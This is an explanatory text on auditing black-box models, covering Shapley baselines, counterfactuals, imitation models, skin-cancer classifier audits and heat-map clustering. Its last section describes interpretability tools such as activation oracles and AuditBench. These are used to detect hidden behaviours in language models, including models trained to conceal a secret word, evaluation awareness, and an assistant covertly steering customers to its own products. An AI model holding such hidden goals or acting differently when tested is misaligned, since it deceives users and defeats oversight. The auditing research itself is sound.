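The weights amount to adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order, noting how much the output moves when i joins, and averaging. For the refused applicant, take as the baseline someone with low debt and an unflagged postcode, who scores 0.2. If debt joins first, it adds 0.3 and postcode then adds 0.4. If postcode joins first, it adds 0.1 and debt then adds 0.6. The averages are:

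- Debt: ½ × (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.45
- Postcode: ½ × (0.3 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25

The shares sum to 0.7, the whole difference between 0.2 and 0.9. Debt alone adds 0.3 and postcode alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.3 arises only when the two occur together, and the Shapley formula splits it equally, giving debt 0.45 and postcode 0.25. An explanation that reports only these two shares doesn't show that 0.3 of the increase depends on the combination.

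Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley shares if the auditor drops the complexity penalty and uses one particular weighting. That weighting forces the fitted sum to match the model exactly at both the baseline and the applicant. In the example, the fit must pass through 0.2 and 0.9, and least squares divides the leftover 0.3 evenly between the inputs. The regression is useful in practice because the software can fit it to a sample of input combinations. The exact formula needs an output for every combination, and twenty inputs have more than a million.

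Many users choose SHAP because of a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley shares are the only ones that add up to the prediction, give nothing to missing inputs, and never fall when a change to the model increases an input's contribution in every combination. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the theorem applies only after someone defines v(S). There are several ways to define it, and the Shapley values they produce can differ widely.

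### The comparison behind the shares

The table gives shares for the same applicant and model under four definitions of v(S). The last two rows are based on a hypothetical population in which half the people have low debt and an unflagged postcode, and the other half have high debt and a flagged one.

| Comparison | Debt | Postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with low debt, other postcode | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
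| One person with low debt, same flagged postcode | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| The population, missing inputs drawn regardless of the known ones | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| The population, missing inputs drawn to fit the known ones | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.35 |

Postcode's share disappears in the second row because the two people have the same postcode. The calculation is correct, and it is a reasonable way to explain why the bank refused this applicant and accepted a neighbour. But a bank that wanted to play down its use of postcode could compare every refused applicant with someone from the same street. An auditor should choose the baseline before seeing the shares. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites advice from Google to use a single baseline only if there is an informative reference value.

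Comparing the applicant with a population avoids having to pick one person for the comparison. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the third row's method gives the average of the shares from comparing the applicant with each member of the population. Half the people here have the same values as the applicant and contribute zeros, so the shares are half those in the first row. The choice of population also matters, because comparing the applicant with accepted applicants would give different shares from comparing with all applicants.

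The third and fourth rows use the same people but treat missing inputs differently. In the third, the interventional version, the auditor fixes debt at high and draws postcodes from the whole population. Half the resulting applications combine high debt with an unflagged postcode, a combination nobody in this population has. In the fourth, the observational version, the auditor draws postcodes only from people with high debt. All of them live in flagged postcodes, so knowing either input is enough to predict 0.9, and the two inputs get equal credit. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two versions agree only if the inputs are independent.

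*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes problems with both versions. The interventional one queries the model on unrealistic cases, while the observational one needs a second model of how the inputs depend on each other. That second model can go badly wrong. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if each of an applicant's values is unique in the data, conditioning on any one of them leaves only that applicant, so every input gets the same share whatever the model does. This could easily happen with incomes recorded to the nearest cent. Smoothing helps by treating nearby values as equal, but the shares then depend on the amount of smoothing.

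Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution method, meaning one that divides credit for a prediction among the inputs, relies on assumptions. They cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions, which would let readers see whether two audits addressed the same question, even though the methods' results could still differ.

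### When one input stands in for a protected trait

Suppose the bank's model has no ethnicity input, but ethnicity and branch are closely related in its customer data. Ethnicity can then receive a share under one version but not the other.

Janzing and colleagues give the simplest case, a model with two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and always equal. The model outputs the first input, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The interventional version attributes all 0.5 to the first input. The observational version attributes 0.25 to each, although the model never uses the second. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a diabetes model fitted to data on 442 patients. The model did not use seven of its ten inputs, but those seven still received non-zero observational shares. They warn that an auditor checking for fairness could wrongly conclude that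 a model is sensitive to a forbidden input.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between the interventional and observational versions depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by their shares. Then they replaced the top features one by one, up to ten, with average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the observational one credited features the model hardly used. The interventional version is the better guide for a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. In a second experiment, the goal was to learn about the biology rather than the model. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40.

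Auditing for discrimination partly serves both purposes. Chen and colleagues showed that the observational version can assign a share to a trait that is not an input to the model. In a model that predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, body mass index received a share because it is correlated with those inputs. They suggest using this to detect a model that depends implicitly on an excluded sensitive trait, though they note that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find inputs that stand in for such a trait. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) likewise says that splitting credit may be desirable for this purpose but is unnatural for finding out what the model uses.

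A non-zero share for ethnicity would give the bank's auditor a lead and little more. The model might be using branch to recover ethnicity, or it might be using debt, which happens to differ between the groups and which the bank may be entitled to consider. A share of zero is no better as proof of innocence. For a linear model, *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) both give the interventional share of input i as

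φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the input's coefficient and μᵢ its average value. If ethnicity has a coefficient of zero, its share is zero for every applicant, even if branch has a large coefficient and the bank refuses one group twice as often as the other. The auditor should therefore measure refusal rates directly, and use the interventional shares to see which inputs move the scores. Branch would show up there under its own name, and somebody would still have to judge whether the bank has a good reason for using it.

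### Global surrogates and counterfactuals

A global surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that the auditor fits to the audited model's outputs and reads in its place. The procedure is ordinary training with the model's answers f(xᵢ) as the labels. From a family of readable models, the auditor picks the g with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) × [ l(f(x₁), g(x₁)) + … + l(f(xₙ), g(xₙ)) ]

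The usual measure of success is the share of cases on which g and f agree, which has the same weakness as average accuracy. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone from one housing estate, which supplies 3% of applicants, and otherwise decides by debt. A tree that splits on debt alone agrees with the model at least 97% of the time but omits the rule an auditor would most want to find. The surrogate may also match the model's decisions using different features. If most people in a postcode use the same branch, a tree that splits on branch can imitate a model that uses postcode.

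A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that leads the model to a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommended counterfactuals as explanations that can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. The usual choice is the nearest one:

x′ = the point closest to x for which h(x′) ≠ h(x)

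where h is the model's decision, here accept or refuse. (For tables this is a search over numbers, while for images someone has to generate a believable altered picture.)

The refused applicant has two nearest counterfactuals. The score would be 0.3 with low debt and 0.5 with another postcode. Both are below the cut-off of 0.6, so either change would reverse the refusal. If the bank tells the applicant only about debt, its explanation is true but omits the effect of postcode. An auditor should therefore ask for all the near counterfactuals or search for them. Which counterfactuals are nearest also depends on the units used to measure distance. Measuring income in euros rather than thousands of euros makes a modest rise count as a large change, so the search will favour changes to other features.

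### How many queries an explanation saves

Queries take time and money, and companies may limit them. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out how much explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. In their set-up, a company keeps its model secret but answers each query with a decision and an explanation. The auditor knows what type of model it is and wants to find out whether it is sensitive to one input, which means that changing only that input would change the decision in at least one case.

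The simplest approach is to test random pairs. If a fraction ε of all pairs get different decisions, the chance that n random pairs include none of these is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε = 1% and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of finding none, 299 pairs are needed. The same calculation gives TÜV Austria's 299 test cases. This approach works for any model and needs no explanations.

For a linear classifier, one counterfactual is enough. Such a classifier refuses an applicant if w·x + b is positive, where w holds one weight for each input and w·x is the weighted sum. The boundary between accepting and refusing is the set of points where w·x + b = 0. To find the boundary point x″ nearest to x, minimise the squared distance subject to that condition, using a Lagrange multiplier λ:

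‖x″ − x‖² + 2λ(w·x″ + b)

Setting the derivative with respect to x″ to zero gives 2(x″ − x) + 2λw = 0, and therefore

x − x″ = λw, with λ = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖²

The shortest path to the boundary therefore runs along the weight vector w, because moving at right angles to w lengthens the path without changing the score. The counterfactual lies just past the boundary in the same direction, so x − x′ is also a multiple of w.

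For example, a bank's model might have three inputs on a common scale, debt, branch code and missed payments, with weights (3, 0, 4) and b = −19. An applicant at (4, 2, 3) scores 12 + 0 + 12 − 19 = 5, and the bank refuses. Since ‖w‖² = 25, λ is 0.2, and the nearest boundary point is (3.4, 2, 2.2). Debt falls by 0.6, missed payments fall by 0.8 and branch code stays the same. From this single query, an auditor who sees only the two points can tell that branch code has zero weight, so the model is not sensitive to it, and that the weights of debt and missed payments are in the ratio 3 to 4. The auditor therefore learns the relative size of every weight in a model that the bank wanted to keep secret. Yadav and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs as a possible solution.

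The result holds only if the counterfactual is the nearest in straight-line distance, but banks may prefer to give customers counterfactuals that change as few things as possible. If distance is instead the sum of the separate changes, the nearest counterfactual here reduces missed payments by just over 1.25 and leaves debt unchanged. An auditor who applied the rule would then wrongly conclude that debt has no weight. The proof also does not apply to a curved boundary, where the direction at one applicant gives an auditor little information about the direction at another.

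Anchors help less. An anchor is a region around a case in which the model almost always makes the same decision, such as "debt above €20,000 and at least two missed payments". The auditor can pick points inside it and use them as labelled examples without querying the model. Yadav and colleagues prove that this gains nothing in the worst case. For a linear classifier with b = 0, multiplying x by any positive number never changes the sign of w·x. A company could therefore offer the ray from the origin through x as an anchor, which would be perfectly accurate but add nothing to what the auditor learned from the decision on x. The number of queries then grows in proportion to the number of inputs, as it does without explanations. Typical anchors are more useful. In an experiment with census data on income, an auditor with ordinary box-shaped anchors reached a lower error with fewer than half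 the queries.

The natural explanation for a decision tree is the path that a case takes through it. If the input in question appears on the path, the auditor stops. Otherwise the auditor changes a value so that the next case takes a different turn. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes, because the auditor has to explore the whole tree. Yadav and colleagues ran the procedure 1,000 times on trees trained on three public datasets. These are the results for the deepest trees:

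| Dataset and input | Nodes | Nodes using the input | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

The savings are large, but all of these trees used the input. Showing that a tree doesn't use an input still requires exploring the whole tree. The procedure also counts an input as sensitive as soon as it appears on a path, even though a tree can split on gender and reach the same decision on both sides.

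All these results assume that the company answers honestly. If it answers from a different model, queries cannot expose the deception, and Yadav and colleagues suggest handing the model to a trusted third party. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor can check the explanations with additional queries. Confirming an anchor's stated accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 18,400 samples under the bound Yadav and colleagues use, so the auditor would do better to test 299 random pairs and ignore the anchors. A false counterfactual is easier to catch. The auditor queries it to see whether the decision changes, then samples points closer to the original input. If the decision changes at any of them, the company did not supply the nearest counterfactual. Failing to find such a point does not prove that the counterfactual is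 the nearest, and for some kinds of model the full check is computationally hard.

### Explaining an imitation

When an auditor can't query the system, a common workaround is to collect examples of its past behaviour, train an imitation model on them and explain the imitation. Unlike a global surrogate, the imitation can be a black box, because the auditor uses it only to run the queries that SHAP or LIME would otherwise send to the real system.

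In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) tested this workaround by repeating an audit of Amazon's product search. Reporters at The Markup, a news site, had collected pairs of products that Amazon placed first and second in its results. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which of the two came first from differences in features such as star rating, number of reviews and whether Amazon owned the brand. SHAP ranked Amazon's ownership of the brand as the most important input and product reviews second.

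Rawal and colleagues trained four more imitations on the same data: a random forest with standard settings and three versions of logistic regression, a linear method. The five models predicted between 69% and 72% of held-out pairs correctly, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer any of them. All five ranked brand ownership first but disagreed about the order of the other inputs. Models that predict about equally well can do so in different ways, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Amazon could therefore dismiss any finding about the lower-ranked inputs as a peculiarity of The Markup's model. It could also point out that every imitation got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong.

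The effect is easy to reproduce with the two-input model. In a population where high debt and a flagged postcode always occur together, a model that uses only debt and one that uses only postcode make identical predictions for everybody. A single query about someone with high debt and an unflagged postcode would show which model the bank runs, which no amount of data from that population can do.

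The method that Rawal and colleagues propose, also called Rule of Thumb, drops the idea of changing inputs. It asks how much knowing an input's value helps to predict what the system did. The auditor fits one function fⱼ for each input j, such that for any subset J of the inputs

C(x) ≈ F( Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G ), summing over the inputs j in J

C(x) is the system's recorded output, and G is the best guess when nothing about the case is known. F is the identity or, for yes-or-no outputs, a curve that turns the sum into a probability. During fitting, the program hides inputs at random, so the sum must give a reasonable guess however few inputs remain visible. fⱼ(xⱼ) is then the importance of input j for that case. The method needs only recorded inputs and outputs, and one fit covers every case. By contrast, for language models, SHAP defaults to 500 extra queries per explanation and LIME to 5,000.

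Rule of Thumb also ranked brand ownership first on the Amazon data, but it gave considerable importance to whether Amazon was the seller, which the explanations of the imitations had missed. Rawal and colleagues see this as a possible sign that Amazon favours products it sells itself, even when another company makes them. They argue that the finding is harder to contest because it doesn't depend on a choice of imitation.

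That is only partly true. Rule of Thumb also fits a model to the scraped pairs, and its results depend on the form of the functions and on how often the program hides each input. More importantly, it credits inputs for being informative, as the observational Shapley version does. If debt and postcode always go together, it must give them equal importance, whether or not the bank's model uses both. Amazon probably sells most of its own brands itself, so "sold by Amazon" could help predict the ranking without affecting it. The two kinds of method can even give opposite directions for an input's effect. For one 30-year-old in a diabetes dataset, age raised the predicted risk according to SHAP but lowered it according to Rule of Thumb.

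Rule of Thumb is therefore most useful when the auditor has to show that a feature predicts the model's decisions, or when no better method is available. Rawal and colleagues note that the Digital Markets Act does not always require proof of a causal link. They read the EU's AI Act as giving market regulators the datasets of high-risk systems but normally no right to run new inputs. The bank's auditor needs to know whether branch itself changes the decision, which requires querying the real model. An auditor who has to work with an imitation can at least train several and report only what holds for all of them. In the Amazon audit, that was the first place of Amazon's own brands.

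## Explaining image and language models

The inputs to the bank's model have names, so an auditor knows what it means for postcode to get a share of 0.25, but a single pixel has no meaning on its own. Smart Skin Cancer Detection, a phone app, shrinks each photograph to 224 × 224 pixels, so an explanation that gives each pixel a share produces 50,176 numbers. Auditors usually view these as a heat map. As with the hip X-rays, the map can't separate features that are in the same place, such as a mole's darkness, pattern and number of colours. It also can't pinpoint the effect of lighting, which changes every pixel. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep*, the computer scientist Su-In Lee accepts that such maps are enough for many uses but considers them unsuited to dermatology, where the relevant features overlap and differ in texture and tone.

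Single words are more informative, and LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's shortcut with words such as "Posting". But a language model's answer can also depend on the tone of a whole message, or on something that isn't in the prompt. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) examined models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. Dividing credit among the words of the prompt can't reveal the secret, because only the model's weights contain it.

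### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, explained classifiers through features that a dermatologist can name. (The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).) They audited five classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model
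- ModelDerm 2018, an academic model whose later version won approval in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), two phone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, a reduced version of the model that won a 2020 competition

The method needs white-box access. The researchers got the apps' weights by unpacking their Android installation files, but the developers of some other prominent models declined to share their weights. The competition winner combined 90 networks, which was too many to analyse, so the researchers retrained three instead. Their findings about SIIM-ISIC may therefore not hold for the winner.

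For each classifier, they trained a generator, a network that redraws a photograph so that the classifier's score changes. If f(x) is the classifier's score for image x, from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant), the generator G takes x and a target c from 0 to 9, and produces a new image G(x, c). Training penalises the generator in three cases:

1. A second network can tell the new image from a real photograph.
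2. The new score f(G(x, c)) is far from its target, c/10 + 0.05.
3. The generator can't turn the new image back into the original.

An earlier version of this method compared the new images only with real photographs that had a similar score. If malignant lesions often appeared beside a ruler, the earlier version's generator might have learned to draw rulers even for a classifier that ignored them. DeGrave and colleagues compared the new images with all real photographs, which removes this incentive.

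They trained ten generators, two for each classifier. One was for clinical photographs, taken with an ordinary camera, and the other was for dermoscopic images, taken through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. From each original image, a generator produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing these two versions with each other makes readers less likely to mistake the generator's quirks for features that influenced the classifier.

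Two dermatologists rejected pairs with visible drawing faults. The researchers kept an original image only if its pairs for all five classifiers passed. This left 92 clinical images, and the researchers used 100 dermoscopic images to get a similar number, for a total of 960 pairs. The dermatologists then worked separately, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which image it had called malignant. They recorded which image looked more like melanoma and how the two differed. Each described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list of features for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add to it. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

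For each classifier, the researchers counted how often the readers noted each feature and in which of the two images it was stronger. These are the main results:

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it |
| Atypical pigment network | Towards malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Dermatologists use it |
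| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Dermatologists use it |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant in clinical ones | May show where on the body the lesion is |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |
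| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant in clinical images | May be skin tone, shadow or camera settings |

For every classifier, the readers noted a darker lesion more often than any other difference, and they noted it in most pairs. All five classifiers had therefore learned to use darkness, which dermatologists also use. In dermoscopic images, ModelDerm treated darkness as a sign of a benign lesion, possibly because it had never trained on such images.

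Counterfactuals can also help an auditor distinguish between kinds of error. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant partly because of its dark colour and atypical pigment network, and the dermatologists on the research team would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the malignant counterfactual for that image had a lighter lesion, more redness and less hair. No dermatologist would regard a lighter lesion as more suspicious. However, agreement with dermatologists is not a measure of accuracy. Scanoma best matched their judgments of which image looked malignant, but other classifiers predicted melanoma more accurately.

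DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of pinkness without a generator, by computationally shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their dataset and running the classifiers again. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. The researchers couldn't test most other features this way because no reliable technique can, for instance, add a pigment network without changing anything else. The evidence for pinkness is therefore stronger than the evidence for hair or skin texture.

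The method can miss a feature for several reasons. A generator learns from its training images, so it is unlikely to draw anything rare in them, such as a plaster on the skin. If surgical ink were rare in those images, the audit could miss a classifier's reliance on it. The readers also record only what they can see and describe, but a faint change may move the score a great deal, so how often they noticed a feature doesn't measure the size of its effect. The researchers chose by eye how closely the new images had to resemble the originals. They reduced the weight on resemblance from the recommended 100 to 3 to get visible differences, and another setting might have produced a different list.

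A generator may also change several things together. If it darkens the surrounding skin, the classifier could be responding to skin tone or to lighting. The researchers consider both worrying, because many cameras reproduce dark skin less accurately. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a Google method that changes one attribute at a time and shows the results to a panel that includes clinicians and social scientists. In photographs of eyes, thicker eyeliner was associated with predictions of lower haemoglobin, a protein in the blood, probably because women wear more make-up and tend to have lower haemoglobin than men. Separating the attributes showed the panel what the model responded to, but the panel needed knowledge about people as well as eyes to interpret it.

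### Counterfactual images without a generator

A generator is itself a black box, so an auditor who uses one is explaining one black box with another. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid this by assembling the changed image from evidence that the classifier has already responded to. For a brain scan that the classifier labels healthy, the procedure is:

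1. Collect scans that the classifier labels as showing a tumour. In each, cover different parts with a constant value and query the classifier, to find a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the tumour label.
2. Find the tumour scan that most resembles the healthy one.
3. Choose a small rectangle in the healthy scan, and move its pixel values step by step towards the values in the tumour scan's set.
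4. Query the classifier after each step, and stop when the label changes. If it doesn't change within a set distance from the original, try a larger rectangle.

Every step works with query access, as long as the auditor has suitable scans. The auditor can also choose the rectangle to test whether changing one part of the anatomy is enough to alter the model's output.

Kelly and colleagues tried the method on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images. They counted an attempt as successful only if it changed the label and the new image stayed within a given distance of the original. Their better version succeeded for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images at fairly strict limits on one measure of visible difference. Two generators did worse at strict limits, but both did better than it on the skin images at looser limits. One generator turned very different originals into nearly identical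 images, so an auditor could learn little from them about any particular case.

The method changes the brightness or colour of a patch, so it can't draw hair or a pigment network, and the result may not look like any disease. Kelly and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to for an audit. If a meaningless smudge changes the classifier's output from "healthy" to "tumour", the auditor has learned something important about the classifier. But a dermatologist can name few features in a smudge, and the researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful. Covering parts of a scan also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, just as partial dependence creates impossible applicants.

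*Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) describes a compromise for deepfake detectors, which try to tell real images from fabricated ones. It takes a generator that other developers have already trained, rather than fitting one to the detector's data, and uses the detector's heat map to direct the changes. The auditor still depends on a second model, but that model has not learned the patterns in the detector's data.

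### Clusters of heat maps

Heat maps take less computation than counterfactual images and are useful for finding shortcuts that have a fixed place in the image. The simplest kind shows the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when pixel i changes slightly. The gradient can mislead when the score is already close to 0 or 1. Suppose surgical ink has pushed a melanoma score to 0.999. Making the ink slightly paler hardly changes the score, so the gradient is close to zero, even though removing the ink could reverse the classification.

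Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the score itself. It starts at the output and works back through the network, giving each neuron (a unit that combines numbers from the previous layer) a share in proportion to what it contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, and the sum over k covers all of neuron j's inputs. Suppose the output is 8, with 6 from neuron A and 2 from neuron B. Pixels 1 and 2 contributed 1 and 2 to A, so they receive 2 and 4 of its relevance. Pixels 2 and 3 contributed equally to B, so they receive 1 each. The pixels' totals are 2, 5 and 1, which sum to 8. Like gradients, this calculation requires white-box access.

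In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a neural network and an older type of classifier, both trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a previously unnoticed mark there naming their source. When the researchers cut out the mark, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they added the mark to a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

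An auditor has to look at the right pictures to notice such a pattern. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that several developers of COVID-19 classifiers published only one to three heat maps each. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead compute a heat map for every image in a class, shrink the maps to the same size, and use software to group similar ones. The software links each map to those most like it and represents the links as a matrix. If the maps formed four completely separate groups, the four smallest eigenvalues of that matrix would be zero and the fifth would not. With real data, a large jump between successive eigenvalues suggests the number of distinct groups, and the auditor then looks at examples from each group.

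The software found four groups among the older classifier's horse pictures. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on the source mark, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. Clustering also revealed that the neural network, which had ignored the mark, used a different shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. It relied on strips that the developers had added at the edges of pictures to make them square, which were usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

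The groups depend mostly on where the relevance falls, so the same mark produced one group for upright pictures and another for wide ones. A shortcut that can appear anywhere, such as hair, is less likely to form its own group, and one that affects the whole image may not stand out at all. The auditor needs the counterfactuals for these shortcuts.

### What an auditor can read inside a language model

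A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through many layers. At each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation. Four tools help an auditor with white-box access to interpret or use these lists:

| Tool | Takes in | Gives back | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | An activation from a middle layer | The next tokens the model would favour if it stopped there | A word that scores high midway but is missing from the answer |
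| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A short list of active features, with labels | Themes that don't belong in the conversation |
| Steering vector | A prompt and a direction to add to the activations | An answer produced under the change, to set beside the normal one | Differences between the two answers |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question in ordinary language | An answer in ordinary language | Hints about a goal or hidden knowledge |

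*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave these tools to an AI agent that searched for hidden behaviours in language models. A human auditor could use them in much the same way to investigate whether the bank's chat assistant steers customers towards the bank's own mortgages.

To choose the next token, a language model multiplies its final activation h by a list of weights W_y for each token y in its vocabulary, which gives y the score h · W_y. The **logit lens** applies the same weights to an activation from an earlier layer. If the name of the bank's mortgage scores high there while the assistant writes that customers should compare lenders, the auditor has a reason to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues used 50 general questions and kept only the places where the early scores differed strongly from the final ones. The lens shows single tokens, so it is better at finding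 a name than a policy.

A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each a is that feature's strength. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of many features, so most strengths are zero. Researchers label a feature by examining the texts in which it is strong. Sheshadri and colleagues took the 50 strongest features at each token and discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme. The auditor of the chat assistant might find a feature labelled "sales pitch" active in an answer that reads as neutral advice.

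These labels should be read with caution. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different features, and that random autoencoders match fully trained ones on some tests. It also points out that information can be present in an activation without affecting the answer. For example, the chat assistant's activations might reveal a customer's ethnicity even if its advice never depends on ethnicity. The observational Shapley version had the same problem because it gave credit to inputs the model didn't use.

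A **steering vector** changes the activations. The auditor runs the model on pairs of contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtracts the average activation for one kind from the average for the other:

v = average h (honest) − average h (dishonest)

The software then adds v, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations while the model answers. If the assistant mentions its sales target only in the steered answer, that is a reason to look further but not proof, because a strong enough push can produce statements with no basis in the model's normal behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues note that one steering-based auditing method works best when it pushes the model almost to incoherence. Steering with v also assumes that a single direction represents honesty. DeGrave declined to use a related method for images, which measures how the output changes along a direction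 for a named concept, partly because of doubts about this kind of assumption.

An **activation oracle** is a copy of the language model with additional training to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and add the activation v of the audited model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

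h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question. The oracle is trained on about a million examples to describe the instructions a model was following, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words before or after the activations. In one demonstration, the audited model had learned to give hints about the word "tree" without saying it. The researchers gave the oracle activations from a prompt that didn't contain the word and asked for the secret word, and it answered correctly.

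Karvonen and colleagues report that activation oracles frequently guess wrong and will answer even when they have little evidence, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. An oracle also doesn't explain how it reached its answer, so the auditor is again using one black box to explain another. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, in which case the auditor learns no more than by reading the conversation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

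Careful questioning can remove some errors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to find out whether a model's activations indicated that it was in a test or in real use. The researchers compared the oracle's scores for the two answers, using activations from three depths. They asked the question with the answers in both orders because an oracle may be biased towards the last option. An auditor who asked only once could mistake that bias for evidence about the model.

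Auditors still need ordinary conversation with the model, whichever of the four tools they use. In AuditBench, the tools helped the agent with some models and hindered it with others, and the best results came from tools that used only prompts. The model's written reasoning is another source of leads, but Madsen and colleagues warn that it can be plausible without describing the computation that produced the answer.

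### Models built to be interpretable

All these methods are meant to explain models trained only to perform well. Developers can instead build in a concept bottleneck, which makes the model base its prediction on named concepts. A skin classifier of this kind would first estimate a lesion's asymmetry and number of colours, then use a simple formula to calculate the risk of melanoma from those estimates. In 2024, DeGrave knew of no such model in clinical use.

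Madsen and colleagues, at Guide Labs, built a language model with a bottleneck just before its output. Steerling-8B has about 8 billion weights and a library of 33,732 concepts, which range from broad subjects to details of style. To make the library, another language model tagged 44 million short passages, and software grouped the tags and removed duplicates. A smaller model then labelled the training text with the resulting concepts. The score of each possible next token y is a sum:

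ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the remainder that no concept accounts for. If a token scores 6, with 3 from "mortgages" and a remainder of 1, then removing "mortgages" at the bottleneck lowers the score by exactly 3, which no autoencoder guarantees. If the remainder were 5, the sum would still be exact, but the concepts would explain very little of the score, so training also penalises a large remainder.

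Steerling-8B also allows a better test of single words because it learns by filling in masked words, so a gap is a normal input. Removing a word from an ordinary language model's input can create an unrealistic case, as covering part of a scan does. A word's effect is the score with the word minus the score with a mask in its place. The model can also retrieve training passages that it represents similarly to its output, though similarity doesn't prove that a passage caused the output.

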